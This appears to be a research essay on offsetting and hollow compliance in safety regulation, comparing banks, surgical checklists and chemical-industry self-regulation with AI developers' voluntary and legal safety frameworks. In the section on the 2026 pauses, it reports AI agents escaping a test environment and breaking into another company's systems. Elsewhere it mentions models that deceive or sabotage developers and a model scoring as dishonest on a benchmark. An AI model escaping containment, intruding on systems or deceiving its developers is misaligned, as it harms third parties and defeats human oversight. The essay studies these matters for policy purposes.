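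To weigh these changes against each other, the study used 252 cases in which a bank failed, needed state support or merged in distress. An extra percentage point of capital was associated with 43 to 51 percent lower odds of distress, while an extra point of risk-weighted assets was associated with 1 to 3.5 percent higher odds.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of the offset rate for a bank that adds 0.8 points of capital and 2 points of risk. In the version of the model where risk does the most harm, the capital alone would cut the odds of distress by 33.5 percent, but the added risk reduces the cut to 28.7 percent, an offset rate of about 0.14. In the other main version, the rate is about 0.05. Both rates rely on the official risk weights, which measure a bank's true risk imperfectly.

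Acosta Smith and colleagues also simulated raising every bank below 3 percent to that level. The average probability of distress fell by 86 percent with 2 points of added risk and by 69 percent with 6 points. The older, risk-based rule limits how much risk a bank can add to offset the newer one. Even if banks added risk up to that limit, the probability of distress fell by about 48 percent, though that estimate was less certain.

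Banks further below the threshold added more risk. On one estimate, a bank with a ratio of 2.5 percent added 1.1 points of risk, while one with a ratio of 1.5 percent added 3.4. The second bank had held only half the capital the rule would require, so it resembles an unwilling AI developer. But it also had to add three times as much capital, and the equation made added risk proportional to the shortfall by assumption. The result is therefore evidence that banks respond more when they are forced to change more, but not that the most reluctant banks offset a larger share of the change.

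The same study contains better evidence that the kind of measure matters. The reforms also raised the risk-based capital requirement, and banks that fell short of the new level reduced their risk-weighted assets by about 0.3 to 1.7 points. This estimate is less robust than the one for the leverage ratio. Both rules were due to become compulsory, but banks seem to have taken more risk under the leverage ratio, which ignores risk, and less under the risk-based requirement, which requires more capital for riskier assets.

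### How banks in other countries responded

The share of a bank's assets that are risky can rise without the bank taking new risks. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $2.70 of capital might use $10 of cash to repay debt. Its leverage ratio rises from 2.7 to 3 percent, and its risky assets become a larger share of the total because the total has fallen to $90.

Evidence from the United States makes this explanation less likely there. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb examined individual securities and found that banks facing the new American leverage rule added riskier ones, rather than just shedding safer ones. The shift began almost exactly when regulators finalised the rule in 2014, four years before it took effect. Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020) adds that the change occurred in securities, not loans, perhaps because buying riskier securities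 is cheaper and more predictable than finding new borrowers.

A comparison of 2017 with 2019 would have missed this offset because it had already happened. A company that expects a rule can rearrange its business in advance, whereas drivers can't offset the protection of a seat belt before they have one. The American banks' overall risk did not increase, since those most constrained by the rule also raised their capital. That implies an offset rate of no more than about 1, which leaves a wide range of possible values.

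British banks behaved differently. *Leverage ratio and risk-taking* (Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena, 2023) compared banks subject to the British leverage ratio with similar banks that were not. The banks subject to the rule did not move into riskier assets, and they slightly reduced their borrowing relative to their capital. The price of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to the other banks', which suggests that investors thought they had become safer. Fatouh and colleagues' theory had predicted some shift towards riskier assets, so the result suggests that even a partial offset is not inevitable.

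### Capital held by choice

*The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) found that euro-area banks offset about half of a higher capital requirement by reducing the capital they held voluntarily. The banks' requirements depended on whether they crossed a threshold of importance to the financial system. Banks just above and just below such a threshold should be similar, so a difference in their capital is likely to come from the rule.

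Say a bank must hold 10 percent capital and chooses to hold 13. If the requirement rises to 11, an estimate of one half implies that its total rises to 13.5 and its voluntary buffer falls from 3 to 2.5. This estimate is the most direct measurement of crowding out in this literature. It shows that required capital partly replaces voluntary capital, whereas replacement is complete in the simple model of a developer with 10 units of safety.

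The reduction was larger at banks with weaker balance sheets, especially those with more loans that borrowers were failing to repay. These banks may have needed extra capital the most and been the least able to raise it. A regulator that wanted to help them would then get the smallest increase in capital at the banks that needed it most.

Banks have a reason to keep some headroom whatever the requirement is, because a bank with none would breach it after its first loss. *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, 2025) uses 17 years of data to estimate how much headroom 17 American and 17 euro-area banks aimed for. The targets fell after the financial crisis, and the banks accepted a higher risk of breaching their requirements. Requirements were rising over much of the same period, which is consistent with their crowding out voluntary headroom, but many other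 things changed too.

Some evidence suggests that banks holding more capital by choice are less risky. Lubberink's *Max Headroom* examined the 99 largest European banks from 2013 to 2019 and found that those with less headroom, meaning capital above the required level, were riskier. The later version of the paper, *Max headroom*, extends the data to 2020 and finds the same association even among well-capitalised banks. If two banks each hold 13 percent capital, but one is required to hold 10 percent and the other 12 percent, the second has less headroom and, on average, more risk.

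That seems to support the view that banks offset required capital more, but selection is a serious problem. Cautious managers may hold more headroom and also make safer loans. European supervisors also set higher requirements for banks they consider risky, so the risk may have caused the requirement instead of the other way round. Those higher requirements leave risky banks with less headroom at any given level of capital.

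The theoretical paper *Voluntary Equity, Project Risk, and Capital Requirements* shows how voluntary and required capital could be connected. In its model, banks hold capital voluntarily when the protection against default is worth more than the savings from borrowing. Banks that can monitor their borrowers cheaply grow larger, choose riskier loans and hold less capital. A binding requirement then makes riskier portfolios more attractive. None of these studies tests whether legal force itself matters. That would require comparing how asset risk changed at banks that chose to raise their capital and at banks that a rule forced to raise it by the same amount.

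### The surgical safety checklist

Hospitals come closer to offering such a comparison, because some adopted a safety practice voluntarily and others under government pressure. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that the surgical team reads out before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that antibiotics were given on time and counts the sponges.

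*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals around the world that had agreed to take part, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals after the province began requiring them to report publicly how often they used a checklist. It covered more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one.

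| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight participating hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If the checklist had cut deaths there by the same proportion as in the first study, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38 percent. More than 80 percent of that expected reduction did not occur. If changed behaviour explained the whole shortfall, the offset rate would be about 0.8, but other explanations have more support.

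Offsetting would mean that surgical teams took new risks because they trusted the checklist, for instance by working faster or accepting frailer patients. The Ontario study adjusted for differences between patients but did not observe how teams worked, so it can't rule this out. Surgeons seem to have little motive to offset, though, because a checklist doesn't remove an obstacle to something they wanted to do, whereas a filter might let a developer release a model it had delayed.

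Hollow compliance is more plausible. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a team can complete the form by rushing through it or ticking the boxes afterwards. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study that the likely explanation was that teams were not really using the checklist. The public reporting rule gave hospitals a reason to complete the forms but no direct reason to hold the conversations the forms were meant to prompt. This resembles Shlegeris's concern about safeguards adopted to satisfy outsiders.

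*Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei et al., 2012) found some support for this at a Dutch hospital. The odds of death were 56 percent lower after operations with a fully completed checklist than before the hospital introduced it. Operations with a partly completed checklist showed no clear improvement. But teams may be most likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are in more danger, so this difference probably overstates the benefit of completing the checklist.

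The choice of hospitals and the study's design also explain some of the contrast. The eight hospitals had local staff committed to the project, and some had high death rates that left more room for improvement. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

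A later programme in South Carolina did have a comparison group. Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, studied 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist with training and support. Their death rate fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. The hospitals that finished may have been better at improving in general, but the result still suggests that a voluntarily adopted checklist can work outside the original trial, and that much of Ontario's shortfall came from how teams used the checklist.

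### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Companies can also fall short of safety commitments they make voluntarily. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. Members had to commit to the codes, but in the early years no outside auditor checked their performance, and the association did not expel companies that did badly.

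*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using plants' reports of toxic emissions to the federal government. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without making the improvements expected of members.

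Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, as Cohen and Einav did for seat belts, to try to remove the effect of selection. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their result on pollution broadly agrees with King and Lenox's.

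In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. The programme therefore appears to have prevented many accidents despite its lack of penalties, even as pollution got worse. Both the accident and pollution estimates depend on finding a factor that influenced whether a company joined but did not otherwise affect its plants, which is difficult to prove.

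One possible reason is that accidents hurt the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. An explosion can destroy equipment, injure workers and stop production, so even a company that joined for its reputation would have its own reason to prevent one. The higher pollution could come from crowding out, if members moved staff from pollution control to accident prevention, or from offsetting, if managers used the programme's good name to run dirtier processes. Neither study separates these causes or compares the voluntary codes with a legal requirement to follow the same codes.

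### How far the comparison reaches AI developers

AI developers have their own reasons to prevent theft of their models and embarrassing failures in front of customers. They have less reason to prevent harm that would fall mainly on strangers and be hard to trace back to them. If the pattern from the chemical industry holds for AI, voluntary safeguards against theft should be more reliable than voluntary safeguards against diffuse misuse. This is an inference from one industry, and the two studies behind it measured very different outcomes.

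The bank studies suggest checking whether a rule becomes more demanding as a developer takes more risk. Illinois's annual audit resembles the leverage ratio in one respect, because the duty to commission it stays the same however much more dangerous a company's latest model is than its last. A framework that requires stronger safeguards at each level of capability is closer to the risk-based rule, but AI developers set those levels themselves, which is like letting each bank set its own risk weights.

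Bank regulators have a related problem because many banks use internal models to calculate their own risk weights. Acosta Smith and colleagues cite Blum's argument that a requirement that ignores risk can help by giving banks less reason to conceal how risky they are. A fixed minimum for all large AI developers could similarly be harder to manipulate than a tiered framework. Combining the two, as banking regulation does, would limit how much developers could offset the minimum while still providing a safeguard against errors in the tiers.

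A study of AI laws should use an early baseline, because companies can respond to a rule before it takes effect. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, but comparing that year with 2027 could miss changes that developers made as soon as they expected the audits. Researchers would need release dates, testing times and records of internal use from before the law passed, and some of that information is confidential.

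Ownership may matter for AI developers too. Some are divisions of large listed companies, some have powerful founders, and some have legal structures meant to limit investors' influence. If Laeven and Levine's result applies to AI developers, there should be more offsetting where investors have more control. However, a founder who controls a developer may care about winning the race or preventing a catastrophe as well as about profit, so owners' power predicts offsetting less reliably than it does in banking.

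The small number of firms is a bigger obstacle. Acosta Smith and colleagues could compare hundreds of banks above and below a threshold. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and the American state laws cover practically all of them, so few similar companies are left for comparison. A change at one developer may reflect a new chief executive or a shortage of chips rather than the law.

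Risk is also much harder to measure for AI than for banks or hospitals. Banks have risk weights and a record of past failures, and hospitals count deaths. Ontario's data included roughly 1,500 deaths, which was still too few to tell a 9 percent reduction from chance. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so a study would have to use substitute measures, such as the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

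AI developers' safety measures also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the law. Suppose a developer spends eight weeks testing a model before a law takes effect and five weeks afterward. If better tools would have cut the time to six weeks anyway, only one of the three weeks is a response to the law. A bank's assets change slowly enough for researchers to compare several years before a rule with several years after it, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Each new model brings different risks, so tests from before and after the law may not measure the same danger.

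## What AI developers have done under voluntary and legal rules

California's law has applied only since January 2026, and most of the evidence on how AI developers behave under it comes from their own documents, their critics and the press. None of it measures an offset rate, but it shows which safeguards developers kept, which they dropped, and which free margins were involved.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

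Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

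While the pledge lasted, it seems to have worked much as one would expect from the argument about chosen safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy was meant to make important safeguards a condition of launching new models, and that it led the company to build stronger ones. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, Anthropic developed filters for users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the standard for the relevant models in May 2025. The filters allowed it to release those models without breaking its pledge. If it would otherwise have held them back, the releases offset part of the filters' benefit, as Anthropic had planned from the start. But Anthropic built the filters at what it considered a reasonable cost, so nobody learned whether it would have paused without them.

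Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it has promised to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it has promised to delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition gives it the most reason to hurry.

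Anthropic gained more freedom to continue training and releasing models. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate, capability thresholds that had proved ambiguous, and future safeguards that no company could build alone.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes another problem with the old policy. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several AI companies of breaking their own rules. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, and Anthropic says it applied the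 stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Still, such pressure could lead to hollow compliance with a promise that no law required.

Dropping the pledge was a withdrawal, not offsetting. Risk would rise if Anthropic released a model that the old pledge would have stopped, but nobody appears to have identified such a model. Version 3.0 also added duties, including a public report on risks every three to six months and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi thought the new version left almost no meaningful commitments about releases.

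Anthropic's stated reasons for the change suggest that SB 53 did not crowd out the pledge, although the timing means it could have, since the law had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier. Anthropic complained that governments had acted too slowly on AI safety, which seems unlikely if it thought the law had made the pledge unnecessary.

### Promises with exceptions

Since April 2025, OpenAI's voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

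The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the world has already become more dangerous. If anyone can use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second such model may add little risk. OpenAI could then release its own model without the usual safeguards and still meet the condition. There appears to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause, which therefore shows only that the company wanted this freedom.

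In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, set itself an unusually precise limit by saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time.

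In the first release, the developer appears to have narrowed a promise so that it wouldn't have to delay a product. The second is harder to interpret, because a score just under 50 percent could mean that the developer treated the limit as a target and improved the model only until it passed, or it could be a coincidence. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. To detect offsetting, a researcher would need to know whether xAI had been on track for a lower score before it set the limit.

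### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused similar training for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the large run's restart date.

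In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

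Both companies gave up training time in these pauses, which no known law required. The pauses are evidence against a simple version of offsetting in which developers always use whatever freedom they have to move faster.

But the pauses also fit Trammell's model of offsetting, in which a developer with *k* = 1 lowers its capability from 3 to 1 when safety falls from 4 to 2. The July attack gave OpenAI reason to think its systems were less safe than it had assumed, so it cut back. Better controls would then let it start again. If it resumed the same run with tighter controls, the result was probably safer than its original plan. If it used those controls to justify a larger run, or agents with more freedom, offsetting cancelled some of the safety gain. Nobody outside the company appears to have the information to tell which happened.

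OpenAI was also under legal pressure when it announced its pauses. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records and stop tests that prompted models to carry out complex attacks (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They did not cite SB 53, and California, New York and Illinois did not take part. OpenAI announced its pauses 15 days later. Pausing training went beyond what the letter demanded, but OpenAI may have hoped to avoid a lawsuit.

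### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out, so it activated "the associated safeguards", which included measures to obstruct attackers.

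The Midas Project claimed that some promised safeguards were missing. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high rating required safeguards against misalignment as well as against misuse by attackers. The misalignment safeguards are meant for a model that deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy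 group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke a hybrid measure by releasing the model too early, which would be non-compliance rather than offsetting. If OpenAI was right, its own wording had left the release date as a free margin, and it used that margin. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public ruling on the dispute.

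Gallagher makes a similar accusation against Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first said that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then that it had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that users had the new model for seven days before Google published its evaluation. If so, Google released the model a week earlier than if it had waited for the report, although it may already have completed the tests.

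### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with California's AI safety law, on 19 December 2025. Two months later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy kept the two separate by leaving any further legal duties to "separate documents".

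SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pause pledge, because the pledge was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic explained the change anyway. A less open company could presumably have weakened such a policy without giving reasons, as long as it made no false statements about its safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) published its own legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, 16 weeks after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of California and the European Union. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework would still contain practices that go beyond the law. The table compares each company's two documents.

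| | Voluntary policy | Document for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on holding back | Delay if it has a significant lead, or until it matches careful competitors | Tiers of risk, but no binding safeguards according to Gallagher |
| Anthropic on cyberattacks | No threshold of their own in version 3.0 | Included |
| OpenAI on holding back | Safeguards at set levels of capability, with an exception if a rival releases first | No release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and no exception for rivals |
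| OpenAI on misalignment | Extra safeguards after a High cybersecurity rating, though the conditions are disputed | No such trigger |
| OpenAI on manipulation | Testing became voluntary in 2025, according to Fortune | Included, but without tiers |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents give some support to the prediction that penalties lead developers to promise less. OpenAI left the disputed cybersecurity trigger out of its document, and Gallagher considers Anthropic's much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. An auditor could check a specific trigger more easily than a general promise to keep risk acceptable.

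But the legal documents are stronger in some respects. Both cover manipulation, as Anthropic points out about its own document, and OpenAI's drops the exception for rivals. Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, which carried no penalties, so fear of penalties can't explain the whole trend. Both companies wrote new documents instead of rewriting old ones after the law took effect, so there is no earlier binding version for comparison.

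California's penalty also seems too small to explain much by itself. The California State Assembly noted that amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, so the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The much larger European fines, the cost of a lawsuit and the embarrassment of losing one may matter more. California can still ask for better documents because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the state must decide how much detail a framework needs when it implements SB 53.

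### Europe's first questions

The European Union's AI Office has publicly gone further than California. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

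Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in Europe.

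In November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies could help measure offsetting, because they might show whether a company tightened its safeguards and then gave its models more freedom.

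The requests and questions are not findings of wrongdoing, and it is too early to see an effect on releases. Staffing may limit the AI Office's follow-up. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, with a proposal to add 38 more staff to the office.

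### Why the timing proves little

Laws, incidents, competition and new capabilities arrived within months of one another. Within two months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating, Google sharply improved its own model, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because of the law or because of its rivals' new models.

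The cause of the August pauses is even harder to infer from their timing. The Hugging Face attack came in July, the EU gained the power to issue fines on 2 August, and the attorneys general wrote on 3 August. OpenAI announced its pauses on 18 August, while preparing a model it thought might reach an even higher level of cybersecurity risk. A researcher who looked only at European law might attribute the pauses to the new power to fine, although the attack is a more obvious cause.

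CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states passed the more modest bills, which followed industry practice, while the strictest ones failed. If developers change little after such a law passes, that is therefore not by itself a sign of offsetting.

The cases are a biased sample because watchdogs look for broken promises and rarely publicise a company that installs a safeguard and keeps its release date. Voluntary policies are also easier to study than confidential reports to regulators. If critics find more failures under voluntary rules, this may be partly because those failures are easier to see.

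### A better test

To test whether legal force matters, researchers would have to compare how the same safeguard changed the free margins of developers that chose it and those that adopted it only because of a law. Outside audits could provide that comparison, because the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised them and Illinois will require them from 2028. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord. If all eight companies train models covered by the law, the signatories hire auditors early, and Amazon and Microsoft wait until 2028, researchers could compare how companies respond to voluntary and required audits.

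The evidence would still be thin. If legal force made no difference, each of the 28 possible pairs among the eight companies would be equally likely to change the most. Both latecomers would then speed up their releases more than every volunteer about 3.6 percent of the time by chance alone, and a less clear pattern would be weaker evidence. Researchers would do better to follow many releases from each company, but a company's releases are not independent because they share the same managers.

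Researchers could compare a single company's models just above and just below the limit of 10^26 training operations. Both groups would benefit from the same improvements in testing tools, but the models below the limit would not face most of the state duties. Changes in their testing time could therefore show how much of the change above the limit came from the tools.

Developers can choose which side of the limit a model falls on, and this would distort the comparison. Researchers should therefore count the models slightly below and slightly above 10^26 operations. If 12 models used between 0.9 and 1.0 times that amount and only 3 used between 1.0 and 1.1 times, developers would probably be avoiding the limit. That would be evidence that they had changed something the rules leave them free to choose, and the models closest to the limit would no longer make a fair comparison.

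The $500 million revenue threshold comes closer to isolating the effect of a penalty, because smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report but do not face the main penalties. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028, so researchers could compare its reports and release decisions before and after. But the company must also adopt a framework then, so the penalty would not be the only change. Few companies are likely to be near the threshold in any one year.

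Most large developers sell their models in every state, so researchers can't use the state laws' different starting dates to compare covered companies with uncovered ones. They can use the dates to compare different kinds of duty, since California's framework requirement starts in 2026, New York's faster incident reporting in 2027, and Illinois's audits in 2028. Developers should respond differently to each duty if the kind of measure matters most, while a required audit should have a different effect from a voluntary one if legal force matters most.

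The table lists what researchers could measure and what else might explain a change.

| Decision | Outcome to measure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Days from the end of training to release, and hours of safety testing in that time | Better testing tools or a rival's launch |
| Autonomy | Longest time a system may work between human checks, and its access to tools and networks | More reliable models |
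| Internal use | Days a model works inside the company before the first public report | A shortage of chips for serving customers |
| Place of release | Days between the American and European launches | Other European laws |
| Training size | Number of models just below and just above 10^26 operations | The cost of training |
| Other safety spending | Share of staff and computing power for safety work that no rule requires | Rapid growth in other departments |
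| Framework wording | Number of promises that an outsider could check | Better knowledge of the risks |

Less safety spending would suggest crowding out, and fewer checkable promises would suggest that a hybrid measure had weakened. The other outcomes could reveal offsetting. Researchers would also need the test described earlier, with the safeguard switched on and off, to calculate an offset rate from them.

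Suppose two developers each start with 10 units of risk and install a filter that blocks 40 percent of it, one voluntarily and the other because a law requires it. Over the next year, similar developers without a new filter expand the use of their systems by 10 percent. At that growth rate, the filter should lower each developer's risk from 11 units to 6.6, a reduction of 4.4. If the volunteer expands by 20 percent instead, its risk is 7.2 and its offset rate is 0.6/4.4, or about 0.14. If the other developer expands by 30 percent, its risk is 7.8 and its offset rate is 1.2/4.4, or about 0.27. Without the comparison group, a researcher would attribute all the growth to the filter and report offset rates of 0.30 and 0.45.

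The baseline for the developer that adopted the filter voluntarily should date from before it began work on the filter, and the baseline for the developer that was legally required to adopt it should date from before it could expect the law. In both cases, before anyone sees the results, engineers should write down how much risk they expect the safeguard to remove. Otherwise, a researcher could later change the offset rate by choosing a different forecast.

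Regulators are in the best position to run this test because they can ask for information that companies don't publish. The European Commission could repeat its November questions before and after each new duty takes effect, and give independent researchers confidential access to the answers. The researchers could then begin measuring offsetting without waiting for another incident.
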